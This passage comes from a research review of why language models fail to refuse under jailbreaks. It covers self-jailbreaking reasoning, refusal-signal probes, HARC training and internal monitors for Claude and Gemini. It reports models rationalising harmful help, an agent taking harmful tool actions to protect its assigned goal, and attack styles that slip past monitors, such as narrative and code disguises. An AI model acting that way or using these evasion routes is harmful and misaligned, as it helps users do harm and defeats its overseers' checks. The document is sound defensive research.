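The instruction also didn't call for written reasoning, so the experiment tests the effect of a safety reminder more than the effect of reasoning in text. The reminder mentions refusal, which may have made the models more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones. The experiment couldn't detect this because it used only harmful requests. Still, the Qwen result shows that a model that complies with almost everything can refuse again without further training.

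The reason imitation destroyed the judgment is less clear. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on compliant answers, and the internal harm signal survived. The imitation models may have kept such a signal and lost only the ability to report it, or their retraining may have been more destructive than Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj did find that imitation changed the models' internal states far more than reinforcement learning did. They caution that they didn't match the learning rate or number of updates between the two methods, or repeat the training runs, so the difference may not come from imitation itself.

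### Reasoning that notes the harm and then excuses it

Without a reminder, thinking before answering often makes models less safe. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) tested nine models under four kinds of attack and found that they usually gave harmful answers more often with thinking than without. Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because users can switch its thinking on and off. Under one automated attack using AdvBench requests, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers 23% of the time without thinking and 40% of the time with it.

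*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found a possible reason in models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The versions trained to reason did so for 60% to 95%, without any attack. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, which is a loose standard, but the increase is still very large.

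In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, the model first made excuses for the request in its reasoning. It might suppose that the user was a researcher, that the situation was hypothetical, or that the law allowed an exception. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*, because the excuses resemble those people use to persuade models. They found none of the common excuse phrases in the public training data of one such model, s1.1, so the model probably didn't copy them from there.

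In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked how to set up a website promoting white supremacy, s1.1-7B wrote that promoting hate is illegal in many places, then that the user might be a student researching extremism. Its final answer first warned that such a site is illegal and unethical, then gave instructions.

The way Yong and Bach selected cases probably inflates the 85%. They instructed GPT-5 to find the excuses by looking for places where the tested model clearly understood the harm and rationalized helping anyway, so reasoning that never mentioned harm was less likely to count.

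They also asked the models whether each request was safe, and the models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Like Kabir and Tiganj's ratings, this test covered only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have done at least as well. This concern is realistic because the pruned Llama that Orgad and colleagues studied had started calling many harmless requests harmful.

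### What the excuses change inside the model

Yong and Bach then looked for changes in the internal states of s1.1-7B using two directions, one for compliance and one for what they call perceived harmfulness. They computed each direction by giving the original chat model opposite instructions, such as to treat every request as harmful or every request as harmless, and taking the difference between its average internal states during the two sets of replies.

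The effect of reasoning training showed up before the model wrote anything. On harmful requests, the original model's states at the last token of the prompt pointed strongly away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed towards it. The excuses therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some may only rationalize an answer the model was already likely to give.

To measure what an excuse adds, Yong and Bach stopped the model after each excusing sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse. Everything earlier in the reasoning stayed the same. Across 102 cases, the average changes in the two scores were:

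| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that the excuses themselves shift the internal states. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect for persuasion, which could push the harmfulness score below zero, but here the model writes the persuasive text itself. Recognition may be intact when the reasoning starts and weaker by the time the answer begins. The comparison measured only the internal scores, not whether the model went on to refuse, so it doesn't show how much the shift affects the answer.

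The steering experiment partly fills that gap. Yong and Bach added the perceived-harmfulness direction just after an excuse, without changing the text. Without steering, about 90% of the answers accurately outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as the steering got stronger, so raising the harm signal could evidently restore refusal even after the excuse.

The direction may partly encode a tendency to use the words "safe" and "unsafe", because it came from replies in which the model labeled requests that way. In a test like the reply-inversion task, subtracting it made the model label harmful requests safe, whereas subtracting the compliance direction made the model decline to help. The two directions therefore have different effects, but a direction that encoded only the use of those words could also change the labels without changing how the model represents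 harm.

The starting level of recognition is also uncertain. When Yong and Bach computed the direction from the model's replies, the harmful requests scored as safe at the end of the prompt. When they computed it from the prompts instead, the same requests scored as strongly harmful. The scores fell with both versions when the model made an excuse, so the fall is better established than the starting level.

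### A signal that drops as reasoning ends

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure later, in the last few tokens of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token in the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close it, a drop they call the *refusal cliff*. Better aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and the score sometimes rose at the end.

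During the long middle stretch, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as the well-aligned ones. The researchers conclude that these models recognize the harm and intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention. Cutting the thinking short made the cliff smaller and the models refuse more often, which fits the evidence that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to abandon a refusal.

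But the probe can't fully support the claim about intention. Its training examples were harmful AdvBench requests that the model refused and harmless UltraChat requests that it answered, so it could have learned to detect harm, refusal or the difference in style between the two datasets. It was also trained only on the final token of the reasoning. A high score in the middle of the reasoning may mean that the model is processing a harmful subject, and a low score at the end that it is about to comply. The cliff would then reflect the familiar difference between positions that encode harm and those that encode the decision, and would not show that the model ever intended to refuse.

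Evidence from attention heads is more informative because it doesn't depend only on how the probe is interpreted. The closing tokens of the reasoning are nearly the same every time, yet the refusal score drops there only for harmful requests, so some heads must bring in information from the earlier text. Yin and colleagues estimated how much each head raised or lowered the score at this point, and found a small number, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered it. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered it most reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, two distilled DeepSeek models in the same work originally gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in one of the test sets.

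So something in a model's final step from reasoning to answer seems to work against refusal, and removing it reduces harmful answers. But the model could also give fewer harmful answers because it has become less capable or refuses too much. The researchers acknowledge that disabling heads may harm unrelated abilities, and that disabling many can make the output collapse.

The two accounts of reasoning may describe the same process, even though perceived harm falls with each excuse in one and the refusal signal stays high until the very end in the other. The cliff studies stretch many traces to a common length and average them, which would smooth out a brief dip at a single sentence. Yong and Bach also chose traces that contained excuses. If the heads that lower refusal at the end attend to those excuses, an early sentence could have most of its effect on refusal at the end. Comparing the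 heads' effects before and after rewriting an excuse would test this.

### How stated severity and stated choices affect actions

An agent that uses tools can do harm by acting as well as by giving information. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this in Qwen2.5 32B, using conflicts in which the model must either do something harmful or lose an assigned goal. They had no internal measure of harm, but they measured how the model's own judgments of harm related to its choices.

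They first asked the model to compare harms in pairs and say which was more severe, and to compare goals by which would be worse to lose. From these answers they gave each harm a severity $H_j$ and each goal an importance $G_i$. They then combined 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts and modelled the log-odds $D_{ij}$ that the model chooses the harmful option:

$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j.$$

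Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta_G$ and $\beta_H$ are the weights on importance and severity. On conflicts not used for fitting, this equation explained 56% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 30% for severity alone and 23% for importance alone. The language model was less willing to commit harms that it called more severe, so its stated recognition of harm predicted its choices.

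Adding a term that let the effect of severity depend on the goal raised the figure only to 59%. An important goal therefore seems to mostly outweigh the harm, without making the model much less sensitive to it. One would expect this if the link between recognition and refusal stayed intact under pressure. But the result comes from one model facing a conflict of goals, and a jailbreak may work differently.

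Jaipersaud and Creager next tested whether a model acts on the choice it states. They had the model answer with a single token that stood for either the harmful option or refusal, then told it to act by calling one of two tools. For every prompt, they also inserted each choice themselves to see what the model did after a choice it would rarely have made.

After an inserted harmful choice, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After an inserted refusal, it did so about 3% of the time. If $w$ is the probability that the model chooses harm, the probability that it acts harmfully is approximately

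$$p = 0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

The model thus almost always refused here after a written choice to refuse, perhaps because the task was so simple. The choice was one token with no reasoning behind it, the action came immediately afterwards, and one of the two tools did exactly what the model had apparently just chosen. An inserted choice works much like a prefill, since the model continues in line with text it seems to have written. Long reasoning that mentions harm but never commits to refusing gives the model less to be consistent with.

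The agreement was weaker when the model had no earlier choice to follow. The researchers placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios and changed only how the model had to respond. They also built a version in which the model had to find the facts by reading a simulated mailbox:

| Form of response | Harmful | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two labels | 37.5% | 62.5% | Not possible |
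| Sentence describing the next action | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Tool call | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Tool calls in a mailbox | 2.8% | About 13% | 84% |

Given the same facts, the model described a harmful next step in just under half of its responses but called a harmful tool in almost three quarters. An evaluation based on written answers may therefore seriously underestimate how often an agent will act harmfully. The two figures come from separate runs, so they don't show the model writing one thing and then doing another.

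The model rarely acted harmfully in the mailbox runs, but only about 13% of them ended in refusal. In most runs it never resolved the conflict, so the low rate of harm may be weak evidence that recognition led to restraint. The labels are also approximate, since one of the researchers disagreed with the automated judge on 5 of 30 runs.

### What a written acknowledgment can show

Chat models often include warnings and disclaimers in their answers, so finding them in a model's reasoning is weak evidence about its internal state. Yang reports that about 80% of harmful answers contained words associated with refusal, and infers that the models knew the questions were harmful. But the list of words included "never", "is not" and "it must", which appear in all kinds of text. Searching for such words can't establish that a model said it recognized harm, let alone that it recognized harm internally.

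Models' descriptions of their own behavior are no more reliable. In examples from Kabir and Tiganj, versions of Qwen that complied with nearly every harmful request rated themselves very likely to refuse such requests. The Llama version retrained by reinforcement learning correctly described itself as more likely to comply than a typical assistant. But the original Llama, which refused far more often, described itself the same way, so the retrained version's correct answer is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

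A model's stated judgment can still be useful evidence if it changes with the harmfulness of the request. Severity comparisons meet this standard better than a single "unsafe" label, because the model had to rank harms against one another and the ranking predicted its choices. But a correct ranking doesn't show whether the same internal state produced both the ranking and the choice.

The steering experiment on s1.1-7B more directly separates the effect of the written reasoning from that of the internal state. Changing only the internal state turned help into refusal even though the acknowledgment of harm and the excuse both remained in the reasoning, so the text up to that point had not determined the answer. Changing the text without changing the state is harder, because the rewritten sentences also altered the internal scores. A forced argument that reverses a refusal in GPT-OSS may work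 by changing the harm signal, by committing the model to a course of action, or both.

An excuse in the reasoning doesn't determine whether the model refuses, either. Yong and Bach also trained a safer version of s1.1-7B, starting again from the original chat model and adding examples of safety reasoning to the training data. About 37% of the safer version's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. Before refusing, it could write sentences very similar to those s1.1-7B wrote before helping with requests it had acknowledged were harmful.

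## Whether the link can be strengthened by training or bypassed by a monitor

If a jailbroken model still recognizes harm, training that ties refusal more closely to the harm signal should make it refuse again. If the attack has removed the signal, the same training should achieve little. The training can therefore help show whether recognition or its link to refusal failed, provided that it changes only the link.

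Developers can also bypass the link by having a separate monitor read the harm signal directly and stop the answer. This only requires the signal to be readable, so a monitor may work even in a model that never uses that signal to refuse.

### How HARC trains harm and refusal together

Chua and colleagues developed HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, after measuring how persona, rewording and code attacks suppress the two signals. The method trains a small set of added weights, about 1% of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and leaves the original weights alone. For each training request it computes two cosines at a chosen layer. The first, $p_{\text{harm}}$, compares the state at the last token of the request with the harm direction. The second, $p_{\text{ref}}$, compares the state at the last token of the prompt with the refusal direction. On a harmful request, the loss is

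$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the margin $m$ set at 0.5. Each term is zero once its cosine reaches the margin and grows steadily below it, which is why this is called a hinge loss. On a harmless request, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, so any positive value costs something.

HARC also applies the same loss to the model's average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using harm and refusal directions computed from answers. This targets attacks that disguise the harm in a request, since the harm signal may then appear only once the model starts answering.

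The researchers choose layers with a score. Writing $v$ for the directions from the prompt and $u$ for those from the answer, it is

$$\bigl(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}},v_{\text{ref}})|\bigr)\bigl(1-|\cos(u_{\text{harm}},u_{\text{ref}})|\bigr)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}},u_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}},u_{\text{ref}})|.$$

A layer scores highly if its harm and refusal directions are far apart but each direction is similar in the prompt and in the answer. Training starts with the two best layers and expands to four, which in Llama were layers 25 to 28. Because training changes the model's states, the researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps and blend them with the old ones.

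The loss has two more terms. One penalizes the model for departing from its original word predictions on harmless conversations. This term has ten times the weight of any other because general abilities are easily damaged. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

The hinge loss does not directly make refusal depend on harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack leaves $p_{\text{harm}}$ at 0.6 and pushes $p_{\text{ref}}$ down to −0.1. The loss is 0.6, all from the refusal term, and it would be the same if $p_{\text{harm}}$ were 0.5 or 0.9. If another attack leaves refusal high and harm low, the loss trains the model to register more harm. HARC can therefore strengthen recognition, refusal or both, which weakens it as a test of the link. Chua and colleagues say that the coupling is indirect and emerges over training. After training, the harm and refusal directions were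 much more similar in the trained layers, but this similarity doesn't establish that one signal causes the other.

### How much HARC reduces attacks

The main test used two rewording attacks, one that uses nested fictional scenes and one that disguises requests as code. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a range of 0 to 1. They call the result an attack success rate, but it measures how harmful the answers were on average, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

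On this scale, the average fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of 4.67, and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B, a factor of 4.75. The six baselines include the original model. The table also gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each version refused:

| Method | Llama, attack score | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
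| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend retrain the model's internal states on harmful inputs, while CAST adds a refusal direction as the model runs. RepBend had lower attack scores than HARC, but only because it refused almost everything. HARC was the only method that resisted attacks without refusing too many harmless requests in both models, and its average on general ability tests matched the original model's.

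Circuit Breakers came close in Llama, though, and it works by pushing harmful states away from their original form, not by connecting harm to refusal. Robustness can therefore improve a lot without repairing the link. Circuit Breakers' poor result in Qwen may partly reflect its settings, since the researchers had to adapt them and still got only a partial improvement.

In two larger models, HARC lowered the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5 72B. But both models refused more harmless requests after training. On a second over-refusal test, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

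These results do not include the persona attack, which would have been the best test of the link because it is the clearest case of recognition without refusal among the attacks that Chua and colleagues measured. After training, the model's states under this attack moved towards those for plain harmful requests, but the researchers report no score for the model's answers.

### Coupling or ordinary refusal training

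HARC's gains could come from the explicit refusals in its training data instead of the coupling. The researchers tested this by adding the parts of the loss one at a time. These scores leave out the fictional-scene attack, so they differ slightly from those above:

| Parts of the loss | Llama, attack score | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
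| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and protection of abilities | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with coupling in the answer | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| The same, with both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Training on refusal examples while protecting the model's abilities accounts for about 70% of the total fall in attack score in Llama and about half in Qwen. The coupling terms account for the rest, without the extra over-refusal that refusal examples cause on their own.

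No version used the coupling terms without the refusal examples, so it's unclear what coupling alone would achieve. The coupling terms also raise the refusal signal directly, which might explain their contribution even if the link between harm and refusal is no stronger. A better test would train only the layers after those that form the harm signal, then check whether refusal follows changes in that signal.

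Training on both the prompt and the answer didn't make the models more robust than training on one alone. Chua and colleagues expected training on the answer to help most against the code attack, where the request shows little harm. It did in Llama, scoring 0.220 compared with 0.270 for training on the prompt (lower is better). In Qwen, however, training on the answer scored 0.330 and training on the prompt scored 0.270. The full method did worse on this attack than either half, scoring 0.290 in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen. Its advantage was that the models refused fewer harmless questions.

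### Why the code attack resisted repair

HARC nearly eliminated the fictional-scene attack and one of the rewording attacks, but the code attack fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. The model's states on code-disguised requests stayed close to those on harmless ones, as one would expect if it had failed to recognize the harm.

Chua and colleagues explain the result by saying that the loss can only amplify a signal that already exists, since its gradient shrinks as a state's component along the harm or refusal direction shrinks. That isn't true of the loss as they define it. The gradient of the cosine between a state $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1 is

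$$\nabla_h \cos(h,v) = \frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(v - \cos(h,v)\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right),$$

and its size, $\sqrt{1-\cos^2(h,v)}/\lVert h\rVert$, is greatest when the two are at right angles. If code-disguised requests had been in the training data, the loss would have pushed hard on them.

A more likely explanation is that training on plain harmful requests carried over to rewordings in ordinary prose but hardly to code. The training data included none of the test prompts for the four attacks. Fine-tuning on refusals alone raised the code attack's score in both models, to 0.455 in Llama and 0.505 in Qwen. Training on some code-disguised requests, alongside harmless code of the same form, would help determine whether the signal is absent or only hard to reach by training on plain examples.

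HARC probably improved recognition of harm as well as refusal on the rewording attacks. One of these attacks had suppressed the harm signal in the request, yet HARC cut its score from 0.470 to 0.060 in Llama. After training, the model's states on these requests moved into the harmful region.

HARC's protection is easy to remove by fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the HARC-trained Llama on harmful answers, about 160 examples removed the protection, compared with about 400 for Circuit Breakers. They suggest that a change confined to two directions preserves other abilities but is also easier to reverse. They have not tested attacks designed specifically against HARC.

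### Latent Guard against a separate safety model

Fine-tuning on compliant answers barely changes the harm signal, even when it removes refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed using their classifier as a monitor, called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its harmfulness score is positive. Latent Guard computes the score from states that the model produces anyway, so it needs no second model and finishes before the answer begins.

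They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model with eight billion parameters that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The test used successful jailbreaks, other harmful requests that the models had answered, and harmless requests that they had refused. Each cell gives the accuracy of Latent Guard first and Llama Guard second:

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
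| Adversarial suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Adversarial templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless, refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. Its largest loss was on templates in Qwen2, and its two largest gains were on persuasion in Llama 3 and Qwen2.

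The persuasion results are surprising because persuasion removed the harm signal in these models more often than any other attack. Latent Guard missed a quarter to more than half of those requests, but Llama Guard missed over four fifths. Persuasive wording evidently makes harm hard for a separate model to detect too, and the attacked model's internal states can retain some evidence that Llama Guard misses.

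These percentages don't show that Latent Guard is the better filter overall. The two guards weren't compared at the same false-alarm rate, and each test set contained only one model's mistakes. Latent Guard also wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless requests that Llama 3 had refused. Those requests were unusually difficult, but a public service would need to know the rate on its ordinary traffic.

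Reading the harm signal can be more selective than adding to it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a prompt monitor caught every harmful request under a prefill attack, with no false alarms. Under the same attack, adding the harm direction throughout the answer restored at most 71% to 83% of refusals and made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

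Deployed systems now use internal monitors, usually together with a second classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe computes a score from Claude's internal states at all layers while Claude produces its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

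Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, though the first part of a harmful exchange may be harmless. An ordinary loss would penalize the probe for scoring that part correctly. The researchers instead average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ and weight each position's loss by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_{s}/\tau)},$$

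where $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can wait for the harmful part. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight and a large penalty.

During a one-month trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. This figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which a separate classifier checked every exchange.

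The probe alone passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, roughly 110 times the share that the full system flagged. It is useful as a low-compute first stage because a false alarm only triggers a second check. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, which suggests that it partly responds to subject matter.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no single method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in enough detail. At the previous classifiers' rate, Cunningham and colleagues would have expected between three and four serious vulnerabilities in that many attempts. The result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to compare the rates precisely.

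### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The study covers only user inputs, not the model's answers.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the results. The researchers' preferred probe first passes each state through a small neural network, then takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens. They compared both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify the same prompts:

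| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Plain requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
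| Requests built up over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests rewritten as a narrative | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Using Flash for the 8% of prompts on which the preferred probe was least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide.

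The averaging probe missed 70% of known jailbreaks, but the preferred probe missed only 2%, so the harm signal was still in Gemini's states. Averaging probably diluted it, and the first result alone could have wrongly suggested that jailbreaks remove it. The preferred probe is also more flexible, so it may use information that Gemini's own refusal mechanism can't.

### Where monitors fail

Rewriting requests as narratives raised the preferred probe's miss rate from 8.58% to 42.46%, and a separate check confirmed that the model's answers to the rewritten requests were harmful. Flash also missed more of these requests, which suggests that the rewriting made some of the harm harder to see in the text itself. A monitor of the request can't detect harm that the model never registers internally. Monitoring the answer provides another chance to detect the harm, which often becomes explicit there.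 Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks which split a request into harmless-looking pieces often became detectable once Claude started putting the pieces together.

Setting cut-offs is another problem, because a change in phrasing or length can shift every score. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. This makes sense when attacks are rare, but a probe can then have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. Their preferred probe had an overall error of 2.64% but missed 42% of the narrative attacks.

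An adversary who knows about a monitor can also search for inputs that keep its score low. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

Some monitors check for signs of a jailbreak rather than for harm. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, then skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal as the model ran. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal mechanism had been removed beforehand, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behavior on 94% of harmless prompts. The method doesn't require the model to recognize harm, but it would offer little protection when the model answers a plainly worded harmful request. Disrupting 6% of harmless prompts would also be too much for most public services.

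### What the repairs imply for the three views

The monitors provide the best practical support for the view that recognition survives when refusal fails. Latent Guard reads the states of the same model that failed to refuse and catches nearly all successful suffix attacks, so information about the harm was available when refusal failed. HARC's results are consistent with this view but support it less strongly, because the method may have changed recognition too and the persona attack has no behavioral score.

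Results on persuasion, narrative rewriting and code disguises favor the view that jailbreaks weaken recognition, because monitors miss many persuasive and narrative requests and HARC barely improves resistance to the code attack. But HARC's success against rewordings suggests that weakened recognition can be recovered. An attack may exploit a poorly placed boundary from the original training, and training on plain examples can sometimes move that boundary.

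Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals gives the most relevant result for the view that a shared representation carries refusal to new requests. Training on plain harmful examples lowered Llama's score on unseen persuasive requests from 0.655 to 0.037, so refusal generalized. It also spread to harmless questions with alarming words, while the code attack became slightly more effective. Refusal seems to depend on both harm and surface form, and the coupling and protective terms helped mainly by making it depend more on harm.
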